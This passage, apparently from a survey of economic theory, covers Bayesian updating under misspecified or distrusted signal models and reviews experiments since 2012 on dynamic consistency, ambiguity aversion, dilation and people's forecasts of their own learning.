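Under this model, even a bad result is mildly encouraging, because the survey went ahead. The firm's forecast is plausible because it gives the three results probabilities of 5/14, 5/14 and 4/14, under which the posteriors average 0.5.

Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, states the general condition in terms of a *grain*. The prior contains a grain of the average posterior if

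prior = g × (average posterior) + (1 − g) × (some other distribution),

for some g greater than 0. To build a model, let the agent expect the real signals with their true relative frequencies but a total probability of only g. It gives the remaining 1 − g to a signal that never occurs and would have led it to the other distribution. In the firm's case, the average posterior is 0.7 and g is 5/7. A grain is always sufficient, and a version of the condition that applies to the parts of a partition is both necessary and sufficient. The 2021 paper could treat the simple condition as necessary too, because it limits how far agents may underestimate the chance of any real signal.

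If there are finitely many states and the prior gives each a positive probability, every distribution of posteriors passes, because g can be as small as necessary. Suleymanov's agent also passes. It would reach its posteriors by Bayes' rule if it thought the announcer always spoke when the ball was red or yellow but stayed silent a fifth of the time when the ball was black. Hearing "not yellow" would then be evidence for red over black, which is how this agent treats it.

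When the range of states is unbounded, some posteriors remain impossible. A signal that the agent thought had a probability of 0.1 cannot make any event more than ten times as likely as before. Suppose the firm's prior for next year's sales is a normal distribution, and a signal leaves the average unchanged but doubles the standard deviation. Extreme sales figures then become thousands or millions of times as likely, and this ratio grows without limit as the figures get more extreme, so no signal with positive probability could produce this posterior. Molavi's condition excludes such posteriors, which have heavier tails than the prior.

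The conditions become weaker as the observer allows the agent to be wrong about more.

| What the agent may get wrong about its signals | Condition on its prior and posteriors |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how often each signal occurs | The average posterior equals the prior |
| Their frequencies | The prior is a weighted average of the posteriors, with every weight positive |
| Their frequencies and which signals are possible | The prior contains a grain of the average posterior |

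Molavi concludes that testing whether people update by Bayes' rule may be infeasible in many settings. An economist who finds that average beliefs have drifted away from the prior can reject the claim that people both use Bayes' rule and know how often each signal occurs, but the data do not show which part is false. An experimenter can tell subjects the true signal model, but must then assume they believe it.

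### Agents who doubt the announced model

Noor and Yang make that assumption the subject of their theory. They think it is too easy to excuse a biased agent by finding some signal model that fits, and they ask for a plausible account of why the agent would hold it. In their account, someone announces a signal model σ, and the agent isn't sure that it is true. The observer sees how the agent ranks acts before any signal and after each signal from each of many announced models. Throughout, the agent maximizes expected utility with fixed tastes. Their axioms for a Bayesian that trusts the announcement completely are:

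- If the agent finds f at least as good as g after a signal from one announced model, and also after the same signal from another, it still does when a lottery decides which of the two models generates the signal.
- When two acts differ only within an event, its choice between them after a signal depends only on how likely that signal was in the states of that event.
- Multiplying a signal's probability in every state by the same number does not change how the agent responds to it.
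- Making a signal less informative, by adding the same amount to its probability in every state, moves the agent's preferences towards those it had before the signal.
- The agent's beliefs respond to the announced model.

The first axiom applies the sure-thing principle to uncertainty about the model. A bookmaker could profit from an agent that violated this axiom by selling the agent a swap from f to g before the lottery is settled and letting it swap back afterward. The third axiom, *homogeneity*, expresses complete trust. The firm that suspected its advertising agency violates homogeneity, because a good result that was supposed to be rare made the firm doubt the agency more.

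Noor and Yang prove that an agent satisfies the other four axioms exactly when its posterior probability for the state ω after the signal s is proportional to

p(ω) × [τσ(s | ω) + (1 − τ)ρ(s | ω)].

The number τ (0 < τ ≤ 1) is the agent's trust in the announcement, and ρ is its alternative model. The largest τ that fits the agent's behaviour is unique, and if it is below 1, the corresponding ρ is unique too. The alternative model may include a signal not on the announced list, much like the signals in Molavi's theory that never occur. But the same τ and ρ must explain the agent's response to every announcement in the set, which is a much stronger requirement than finding a model for one updating rule.

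One of their examples is a text message, apparently from a sibling, that asks for money. It might come from a scammer, who would send it whether or not the sibling needed money. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that your sibling needs money and a 99% chance that messages from this number are genuine. In both columns below, a genuine request is 90 times as likely if your sibling needs money as it is if they don't.

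| | Sibling who often texts | Sibling who rarely texts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a genuine request if in need | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Chance of a genuine request if not in need | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of need after the request, with complete trust | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Trust in the number after the request | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Probability of need after the request, with 99% trust beforehand | 0.92 | 0.32 |

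The final row is a weighted average of 0.96, the right belief if the message is genuine, and 0.2, the right belief if a scammer sent it. The weight on 0.96 is your updated trust in the phone number, and the weight on 0.2 is the remaining probability. If lending is worth 1 when your sibling needs the money and −1 otherwise, you should lend to the sibling who often texts and refuse the other, although you began with the same doubts about both.

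Rarity can also strengthen a signal. If you thought a sibling who normally calls would text only in an emergency, an unexpected text would make you more confident that they needed help. Noor and Yang's theory allows for this because it does not specify the alternative model in advance. They point out that several well-known theories of biased updating, including Epstein and colleagues' theory of temptation, keep homogeneity and drop a different axiom. Researchers can therefore distinguish distrust from these biases by changing a signal's rarity while keeping its likelihood ratio fixed.

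Distrust can also look like confirmation bias, as with the firm that thinks there is a 50% chance that the survey company just tosses a coin. If the survey is really right 80% of the time, the firm's posteriors average 0.5 when its prior is 0.5, 0.715 when its prior is 0.7, and 0.285 when its prior is 0.3. With the prior of 0.7, for example, good results arrive 62% of the time, and the firm moves to about 0.81 after a good result and 0.56 after a bad one. On average, the firm becomes more convinced of whatever it already thought more likely, but only because it expects the results to be closer to evenly split than they are.

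The requirement that τ and ρ stay fixed is most plausible when the announcements are similar. An agency that wants the firm to think demand is high will always report a good result if good results point to high demand. If it announced a survey in which bad results pointed to high demand, it would always report a bad one, and no single alternative model would cover both cases. The announcement might also affect trust, since an agency that claims its surveys are never wrong may lose credibility. Noor and Yang accept both limits and restrict the set of announced models accordingly.

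### Forecasts of the signals themselves

An observer who knows nothing about an agent's beliefs about the state may still be able to ask what signal it expects next. *Forecasts and Conditionally I.I.D. Models* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2026) studies when such forecasts could come from a Bayesian learning about a process with stable but unknown chances, such as repeated tosses of a coin that may be biased. With two periods and two outcomes, the forecasts need to satisfy only two conditions. Under *symmetry*, the agent gives a good result followed by a bad one the same probability as a bad result followed by a good one. Under *reinforcement*, seeing an outcome makes the agent think it more likely next time.

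Suppose the firm gives the first survey an even chance of coming back good. If it trusts the 80% figure and updates correctly, the probability it gives to a good second survey is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 after a good first result and 0.32 after a bad one. The sequences good-then-bad and bad-then-good then each have a probability of 0.16, so the forecasts pass.

| Response to the first survey | Chance of a second good result after a good one | After a bad one | Good then bad | Bad then good |
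|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Half the correct change | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Half after good results only | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.205 | 0.160 |

The firm that always underreacts passes too, because its forecasts match those of a Bayesian who thinks surveys are right about 71% of the time. The firm that underreacts only to good news violates symmetry, and a gambler who thinks tails is due after heads violates reinforcement.

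With more than two outcomes, the test uses a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability the agent gives to outcome i followed by outcome j. A Bayesian of this kind considers various possible sets of chances, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and gives each θₖ a weight wₖ. The entry is therefore

Σₖ wₖ × θₖ(i) × θₖ(j).

A matrix is *completely positive* if it can be written as a sum of this form with no negative numbers. Fudenberg and Lanzani prove that forecasts for two periods pass exactly when their matrix is completely positive. Complete positivity is hard to check in general, but with at most four outcomes one only needs to check that the matrix is positive semidefinite, which is a standard calculation.

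Two periods are too few to distinguish learning from a belief in streaks. An agent might be sure that half of all surveys are good in the long run but think that each result has a 59% chance of repeating the one before. Over two periods, its forecasts would match those of the firm that always underreacts. A third period would distinguish this agent from any agent learning about a fixed chance. The agent that believes in streaks gives the sequence good, bad, good a probability of 0.5 × 0.41 × 0.41, or about 0.08, and the sequence good, good, bad a probability of 0.5 × 0.59 × 0.41, or about 0.12. An agent learning about a fixed chance would give the two sequences the same probability, since each contains two good results and one bad.

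### How much a wrong model can excuse

If an observer knows only an agent's prior and posteriors over a few states, calling it a Bayesian with a wrong model explains almost nothing, because the description would fit nearly any behaviour. The observer learns more by asking what else the agent would have to believe. The firm that moves to 0.8 or 0.6 must have thought there was more than a 1/6 chance of some third result, such as the company abandoning the survey. The observer could check this by asking the firm or offering it a bet. If the firm then watched twenty surveys of unrelated products all come back good or bad, it would have seen an outcome that had a probability of less than 3% under its model. Keeping the model after a hundred such surveys would be hard to defend, even if the firm followed Bayes' rule after each one.

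Introspection-proofness is one way to rule out such models. It allows the firm to think that a survey with 80% accuracy has 65% accuracy, because the firm expects good and bad results equally often and sees them equally often. It excludes the firm that suspected an honest advertising agency, because that firm expected 75% of results to be good but would see only 50%. This may exclude too much, since someone who receives one message from a sibling, or one report from an unfamiliar agency, has no long record to compare with their model and may be right to be suspicious.

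Finding a model that fits an agent's posteriors also doesn't show that the agent plans with that model. If a firm moves to 0.65 or 0.35 while believing the 80% figure, an observer who sees only its posteriors could supply the 65% model and call the firm consistent, but a bookmaker who could trade with the firm before the survey would still make money. To find out whether an agent will keep to its plans after it sees the evidence, one has to observe what it expects or chooses beforehand.

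## Experiments since 2012: what people expect to learn and what they do

Since 2012, economists have run several experiments on belief updating that record people's choices or predictions before they see a signal, as well as what they believe afterward. Many other experiments record only the later beliefs, so they can't show whether people had a plan or expected to learn what they learned. In the newer experiments, people who dislike ambiguity rarely keep a plan once news makes it ambiguous, though many seem to know this about themselves.

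### Plans that change with the news

Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, adapted Ellsberg's urn for 157 subjects in Rotterdam. In each session, another participant filled a bag with 200 numbered cards and drew one. Sixty-six cards were red, and the other 134 were blue or yellow in a proportion the subjects did not know. Half the cards of each colour had odd numbers. Subjects chose a colour to bet on if the drawn card was odd and a colour to bet on if it was even. A winning bet paid €10.

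Betting on blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones covers exactly 67 cards, however many are blue. Betting on red in both cases covers 66. A subject who dislikes ambiguity can therefore avoid it with the mixed bet and have a slightly better chance of winning than with red. The experimenters then announced whether the card was odd or even and let the subjects choose again. The mixed bet no longer protected against ambiguity, because a subject who had planned to bet on blue and heard "odd" now had anywhere from 1 to 67 winning cards out of 100, against a known 33 for red.

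A dynamically consistent subject stays with blue. A consequentialist subject makes the same choice they had made earlier from a separate bag of 100 cards, 33 of them red, with no announcement. Ambiguity-averse subjects chose red from that bag, so they could satisfy both principles only by giving up the extra winning card from the start.

Judging by their choices from the separate bag, 51 subjects were averse to ambiguity and 66 were neutral. Among the averse subjects, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism, compared with 21% for each among the neutral subjects. The pattern is clearest among the 22 averse subjects who began with the mixed bet. After the announcement, 17 of them switched to red and only four kept to their plan.

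Nineteen averse subjects satisfied both principles, 18 of them by betting on red throughout. An agent with a rectangular set of priors would do the same, because it would treat the number of blue cards among the odd cards as unrelated to the number among the even cards. But a rectangular set has to fit the news an agent expects, and these subjects did not know they would hear anything before the bet settled. Bleichrodt and colleagues think the subjects were taking a shortcut. It is easier to see that red has known odds than that the mixed bet does, and the extra card was worth only five cents.

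The surprise announcement also limits what we can conclude from the switches to red. By Hill's standard, people are inconsistent only if they depart from a plan for news they thought they might receive. The subjects came close to making such a plan when they chose a colour for each case, but they did not expect to reconsider it, so the experiment can't show whether they would have foreseen their change of mind.

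In 2012, Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort published a similar test in which subjects only imagined receiving the news. Bleichrodt and colleagues compare those results with their own. In both experiments, 73% of subjects satisfied consequentialism. The share who satisfied dynamic consistency was 66% in the later experiment and 32% in the earlier one, but most of the difference comes from subjects who bet on red throughout. Not counting them as consistent lowers the later figure to 39%. Among ambiguity-averse subjects it is then 17.6%, against 14.5% in the earlier experiment. This agreement is reassuring because the experiments also measured ambiguity aversion differently. Dominiak and co-authors asked subjects how strong their preferences were, whereas Bleichrodt and colleagues inferred aversion from paid choices.

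In *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, Georgalos (2021) asked whether people who violate one of the principles do so as part of a deliberate strategy. He classified subjects as resolute planners, sophisticated planners who practise consistent planning, or naive planners who make plans they later abandon.

Siniscalchi's urn problem would distinguish the three types of agent when yellow pays 1. A sophisticated agent takes the safe half-bet, while a resolute one waits for the news and bets on red. A naive agent also waits, planning to bet on red, but then bets on black.

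Georgalos found that among subjects who were not neutral towards ambiguity, most were sophisticated, a few were naive and very few were resolute. He also rejected Bayesian updating for more than half of all his subjects. His results, like those of the Rotterdam experiment, suggest that few people update to protect a plan, as Hanany and Klibanoff's agent does. His results also suggest that most people who would change their minds allow for this in advance, as Siniscalchi's agent does. The Rotterdam subjects could not do this because they didn't know a second choice was coming.

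### Messages that may be false

Under full Bayesian updating, a signal of unknown reliability should make people less sure of a bet's odds, even if they knew those odds beforehand. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019) tested this with 91 Princeton students in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*. A computer drew a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours, and subjects could win $20 by betting on the right colour. The computer then named a colour. A chip drawn from a bag with an unknown mix of two kinds of chips determined whether it named the ball's colour or the other one. The experimenters measured how much the bet was worth to each subject with and without the message.

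Suppose a maxmin subject cares only about expected winnings and thinks the message has between a 20% and an 80% chance of being true. Before the message, the bet is worth $10. After it, each colour has a worst-case probability of 20%, so the bet is worth $4 whatever the message was and whichever colour the subject picks. As with the two coin tosses, maximum-likelihood updating gives the same result, and the subject should be willing to pay to avoid the message.

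Shishkin and Ortoleva analysed 89 subjects and classed 35 as ambiguity averse. The median averse subject valued a bet on an urn with known contents $2.50 more highly than a bet on one with unknown contents. Yet after the message, 57% of the averse subjects valued the bet on the known urn the same as before, only 31% valued it less, and 11% valued it more.

Subjects also chose whether to hear a message when hearing it raised or lowered their prize by up to $5. Among subjects averse to ambiguity, 37% would hear the message only if the prize increased, but so would 43% of those neutral towards ambiguity. The theory predicts that neutral subjects will be indifferent to hearing the message, so the averse subjects' choices may not be evidence of dilation. Many people may dislike interpreting a confusing message.

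The result for ambiguity-averse subjects is stronger than the sample of 35 suggests. The experimenters used the first valuation of the known urn both to classify subjects and to measure the effect of the message. A subject who overstated that value by mistake would look ambiguity averse and would then seem to lower it after the message. Such errors would make dilation look more common than it is. The median valuation among the 17 ambiguity-seeking subjects rose by $1, as the theory predicts, but errors in the other direction make this result less reliable, since some of these subjects may only have understated the first value.

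Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest two main explanations for the averse subjects' behaviour. The subjects may use a different updating rule, such as Hanany and Klibanoff's, under which an averse agent would not react to the message. Or they may first decide whether a message is worth processing, and ignore it if it could only make them worse off. They had to click on the reported colour, so they at least noticed it.

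The first explanation fits poorly with the Rotterdam experiment, where few averse subjects kept their plans. The second could explain why people seem to keep their original valuation in one experiment and abandon their original plan in the other. Someone who ignores the computer's message has no reason to change the value of the bet, while ignoring whether the card is odd or even leads a person to treat the second choice as a bet on the whole bag, where red is the only single colour with known odds. Neither experiment tested this directly.

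A signal of unknown reliability can also be informative, as in Epstein and Halevy's (2019) *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, an experiment in Toronto with just over 150 subjects. An urn held ten balls, either nine red and one black or the reverse, with equal probability. To produce a signal, the experimenters drew a ball from a second urn, which held the same mix of ten balls plus equal numbers of extra red and black ones. One group knew that there were five extra balls of each colour, while the other knew only that there were either none or 45 of each.

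Each subject picked a colour to bet on and then compared the bet with lotteries that had known chances of winning. The value of the bet was the chance of winning at which the subject found the lottery and the bet equally good. Subjects gave one value before they heard about the signals and one for each signal they might see. Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities of winning.

| Extra balls of each colour | After a favourable signal | After an unfavourable signal | Average |
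|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The two signals are equally likely, so the values a Bayesian assigns after each should average to the original value. This holds even if the subject misjudges how likely each number of extra balls is, as long as the subject uses the same belief after both signals. But a cautious subject might treat good news as weak and bad news as strong. That would give values of 0.53 and 0.18, which average about 0.36.

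The share of subjects whose average was within 2.5 percentage points of their original value was 47% when they knew how reliable the signal was and 31% when they didn't. These figures rose to 64% and 40% after Epstein and Halevy dropped subjects who gave contradictory answers or who moved in the wrong direction after a signal. Among the remaining subjects, the share whose average was below the original value increased from 14% to 27% when the reliability was unknown, but the share whose average was above it also increased, from 23% to 33%, so not knowing the reliability did not make everyone more cautious.

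This test is lenient, because a subject who ignores both signals or underreacts equally to both still passes. In the group that knew the signal's reliability, only 13% of subjects gave a value close to 0.66 after a favourable signal. The test also does not measure what subjects expected to learn, since they gave their original value before they knew a signal was coming.

The Toronto experiment gave subjects more reason to pay attention than the Princeton one. In Princeton, subjects who had no reason to think the messages were more often true than false lost nothing by ignoring them. In Toronto, every signal was more likely to point to the right colour than the wrong one, so ignoring it wasted information. Subjects who tried to use the signals had to decide how much weight to give them, and they could weight good and bad news differently.

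### Predicting what one will learn from oneself

Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019), in *Learning about One's Self*, measured what people expected to learn and what they actually learned. In Munich, 187 people worked on two days over a three-week experiment. On each day they could complete up to 40 screens of a tedious task, such as moving sliders to set positions, and earned less for each additional batch. The researchers counted 20 or more screens as high effort.

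Before the first working day, participants gave probabilities for the four possible combinations of high and low effort on the two days. After the first day, they gave the probability that they would put in high effort on the second. The early answers imply a prediction of the later one. Suppose someone's early probabilities are as follows.

| | High effort on the second day | Low effort on the second day |
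|---|---|---|
| High effort on the first day | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Low effort on the first day | 0.1 | 0.2 |

This person now assigns a probability of 0.6 to high effort on the second day. If they work hard on the first day, they should expect to raise it to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. If they do not, they should expect to lower it to 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. Weighted by the probabilities for the first day, these posteriors average 0.6. Any four probabilities produce a plausible forecast in this way, so the experiment can't detect a forecast that disagrees with its own prior, but it can detect whether a participant later updates more or less than their early answers implied.

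To judge whether participants learned the right amount, the researchers needed to know how informative the first day was. Of those who worked hard on the first day, 73% did so on the second, compared with 9% of the others. High effort on the first day was 3.57 times as common among people who worked hard on the second day as among those who did not. Before the experiment, the average participant assigned a probability of 61.4% to high effort on the second day, or odds of about 1.59 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 3.57 gives a posterior of 85%, the benchmark for beliefs after high effort on the first day.

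| Probability of high effort on the second day | People with low effort on the first day | People with high effort on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Stated before the first day | 37% | 79% |
| Posterior implied by those early answers | 30% | 81% |
| Posterior stated after the first day | 18% | 84% |
| Bayesian benchmark | 13% | 85% |
| Actual frequency | 7% | 75% |

Participants' stated posteriors did not differ significantly from the benchmark. But people who had worked little lowered their probability by almost 20 points, while their early answers implied a fall of only about 8. After a good first day, the change was small and close to what participants had predicted. The table excludes 16 people who had given zero probability to the effort they then made, because Bayes' rule is undefined for events with zero probability.

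Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann conclude that people learn well from their own behaviour but do not expect to. Participants could win a prize for accurate predictions. Predicting after the first day instead of before it raised their chance of winning by 4.8 percentage points, but their early answers implied that they expected a gain of only 0.6 points. Someone with such beliefs would still accept free evidence, as they should according to Good's theorem, but would pay too little for it. For example, they might buy a year's gym membership without first paying by the visit to find out how often they would go.

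Participants were also too optimistic about how hard they would work. Before the first day, 70% chose high effort when asked to commit. Participants put the probability that they would work hard at 64% on average, and 54% did. They resemble Strotz's student, except that they partly foresaw their change of mind. They updated correctly from an inflated prior but remained too optimistic. Their average forecast for the second day fell from 61% to 54%, but only 44% worked hard that day.

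The finding that people learned the right amount depends on the benchmark. The researchers applied the whole group's figures to the group's average prior, but people who went on to work little had started with a prior of 37%, and those who went on to work hard had started with 79%. Applying the same method to these separate priors gives posteriors of roughly 6% and 93%, so both groups would seem to have underreacted. This second benchmark is too demanding, because part of the link between the two days reflects lasting differences that participants already knew about. If half of them had always known that they were hard workers and the other half that they were not, the first day would predict the second perfectly across the group without anyone learning anything.

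The evidence that participants underestimated their learning is stronger, because it comes from comparing their later answers with their earlier ones. Participants may have overstated their chance of working hard so that the prize would motivate them. To check this, the researchers told a random half, just after they answered, that the prediction would count for the prize. These participants worked no harder than the others. Some participants switched from moving sliders to counting zeros on the second day, but this did not noticeably affect their learning or how much they underestimated it. The experiment covered only one round of learning, so it doesn't show whether people expect to learn more from experience once they have already learned from it.

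In *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026), participants underreacted to signals when judging an underlying state but overreacted to the same signals when predicting future outcomes. The paper attributes most of this gap to people simplifying the two tasks in different ways.

The firm with the 80% survey shows how hard it is to explain this with a single wrong model. Suppose a good result moves the firm's probability of high demand to 0.65 instead of the correct 0.8. If the firm overreacts when predicting a second survey, it gives another good result a probability above the correct 0.68. But given its belief about demand, that probability should be at most 0.65, even if it thought the second survey was certain to be right. A model in which surveys are equally reliable in both states therefore can't account for both answers. An experimenter who asks only one of the two questions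 may find the opposite bias from one who asks only the other.

### Doubts about the stated odds

In most updating experiments, researchers tell subjects how likely each signal is and assume that the subjects believe them. Noor and Yang cite two recent experiments that suggest subjects don't. In the first, by Tashfeen Saeed, average posteriors changed when the observed signal became rarer in both states, even though the prior and the likelihood ratio stayed the same. This violates homogeneity, the axiom that expresses complete trust.

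Saeed (2026), in *Decomposing Belief Updating*, registered a design for 800 participants. Two bags hold different proportions of coloured balls. One bag is chosen at random, a sample is drawn from it, and participants judge which bag the sample came from. The number of balls drawn and the contents of the bags vary from round to round.

In such a task, one sample can be less probable than another but equally informative. Suppose one bag has two-thirds red balls and one-third blue, and the other has the reverse. The probability of drawing a red ball is 2/3 from the first bag and 1/3 from the second. The probability of drawing red, red and blue in that order is 4/27 from the first and 2/27 from the second. Each sample is twice as likely to come up with the first bag as with the second, so with equal priors, both should lead to a posterior of 2/3 for the first bag.

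A difference between the answers would not by itself show distrust, because participants may also misjudge the probability of a longer sample or find the sample harder to combine with the prior. The registered design can help separate these explanations. One group reports only posteriors. Other groups also report how likely the sample was from each bag, or see the correct likelihoods before giving their posteriors. If rarity stopped mattering once people saw the correct likelihoods, miscalculation would be the better explanation. Distrust also seems less natural here than with a text message asking for money, because the questions are hypothetical and nobody has a reason to lie about the bags.

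In the second experiment, Hu (2026) studied people's beliefs after sequences of signals of different lengths. According to Noor and Yang, 95% of subjects behaved as though they were not fully confident in the stated odds. Longer sequences can separate doubts that look identical after one signal. For example, a firm that is sure surveys are right 65% of the time reacts to one good result exactly as the firm that suspects coin tosses does. After a second good result, the first firm's belief rises to about 0.78, but the suspicious firm's rises only to about 0.75 because that firm still thinks both results may have come from coin tosses. A firm that fully trusted the 80% figure would reach 0.94.

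The figure of 95% is consistent with the Toronto experiment, in which 47% of subjects passed a test of Bayesian updating when they knew the signal's reliability, because a subject can pass that test without trusting the stated odds. The signal in Toronto matched the more common colour in the urn 70% of the time. Someone who treated it as only 60% reliable would give values of 0.58 and 0.42 after the two signals instead of 0.66 and 0.34, but would still pass because the values average 0.5.

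The Munich results are also compatible with widespread doubt about stated odds. Nobody told the participants how well their effort on one day would predict their effort on the next, so they had no stated odds to doubt. The researchers also compared group averages with the Bayesian benchmark, so individual errors could cancel out. Complete confidence in stated odds is a much stricter standard, since a person with even a slight doubt does not meet it.
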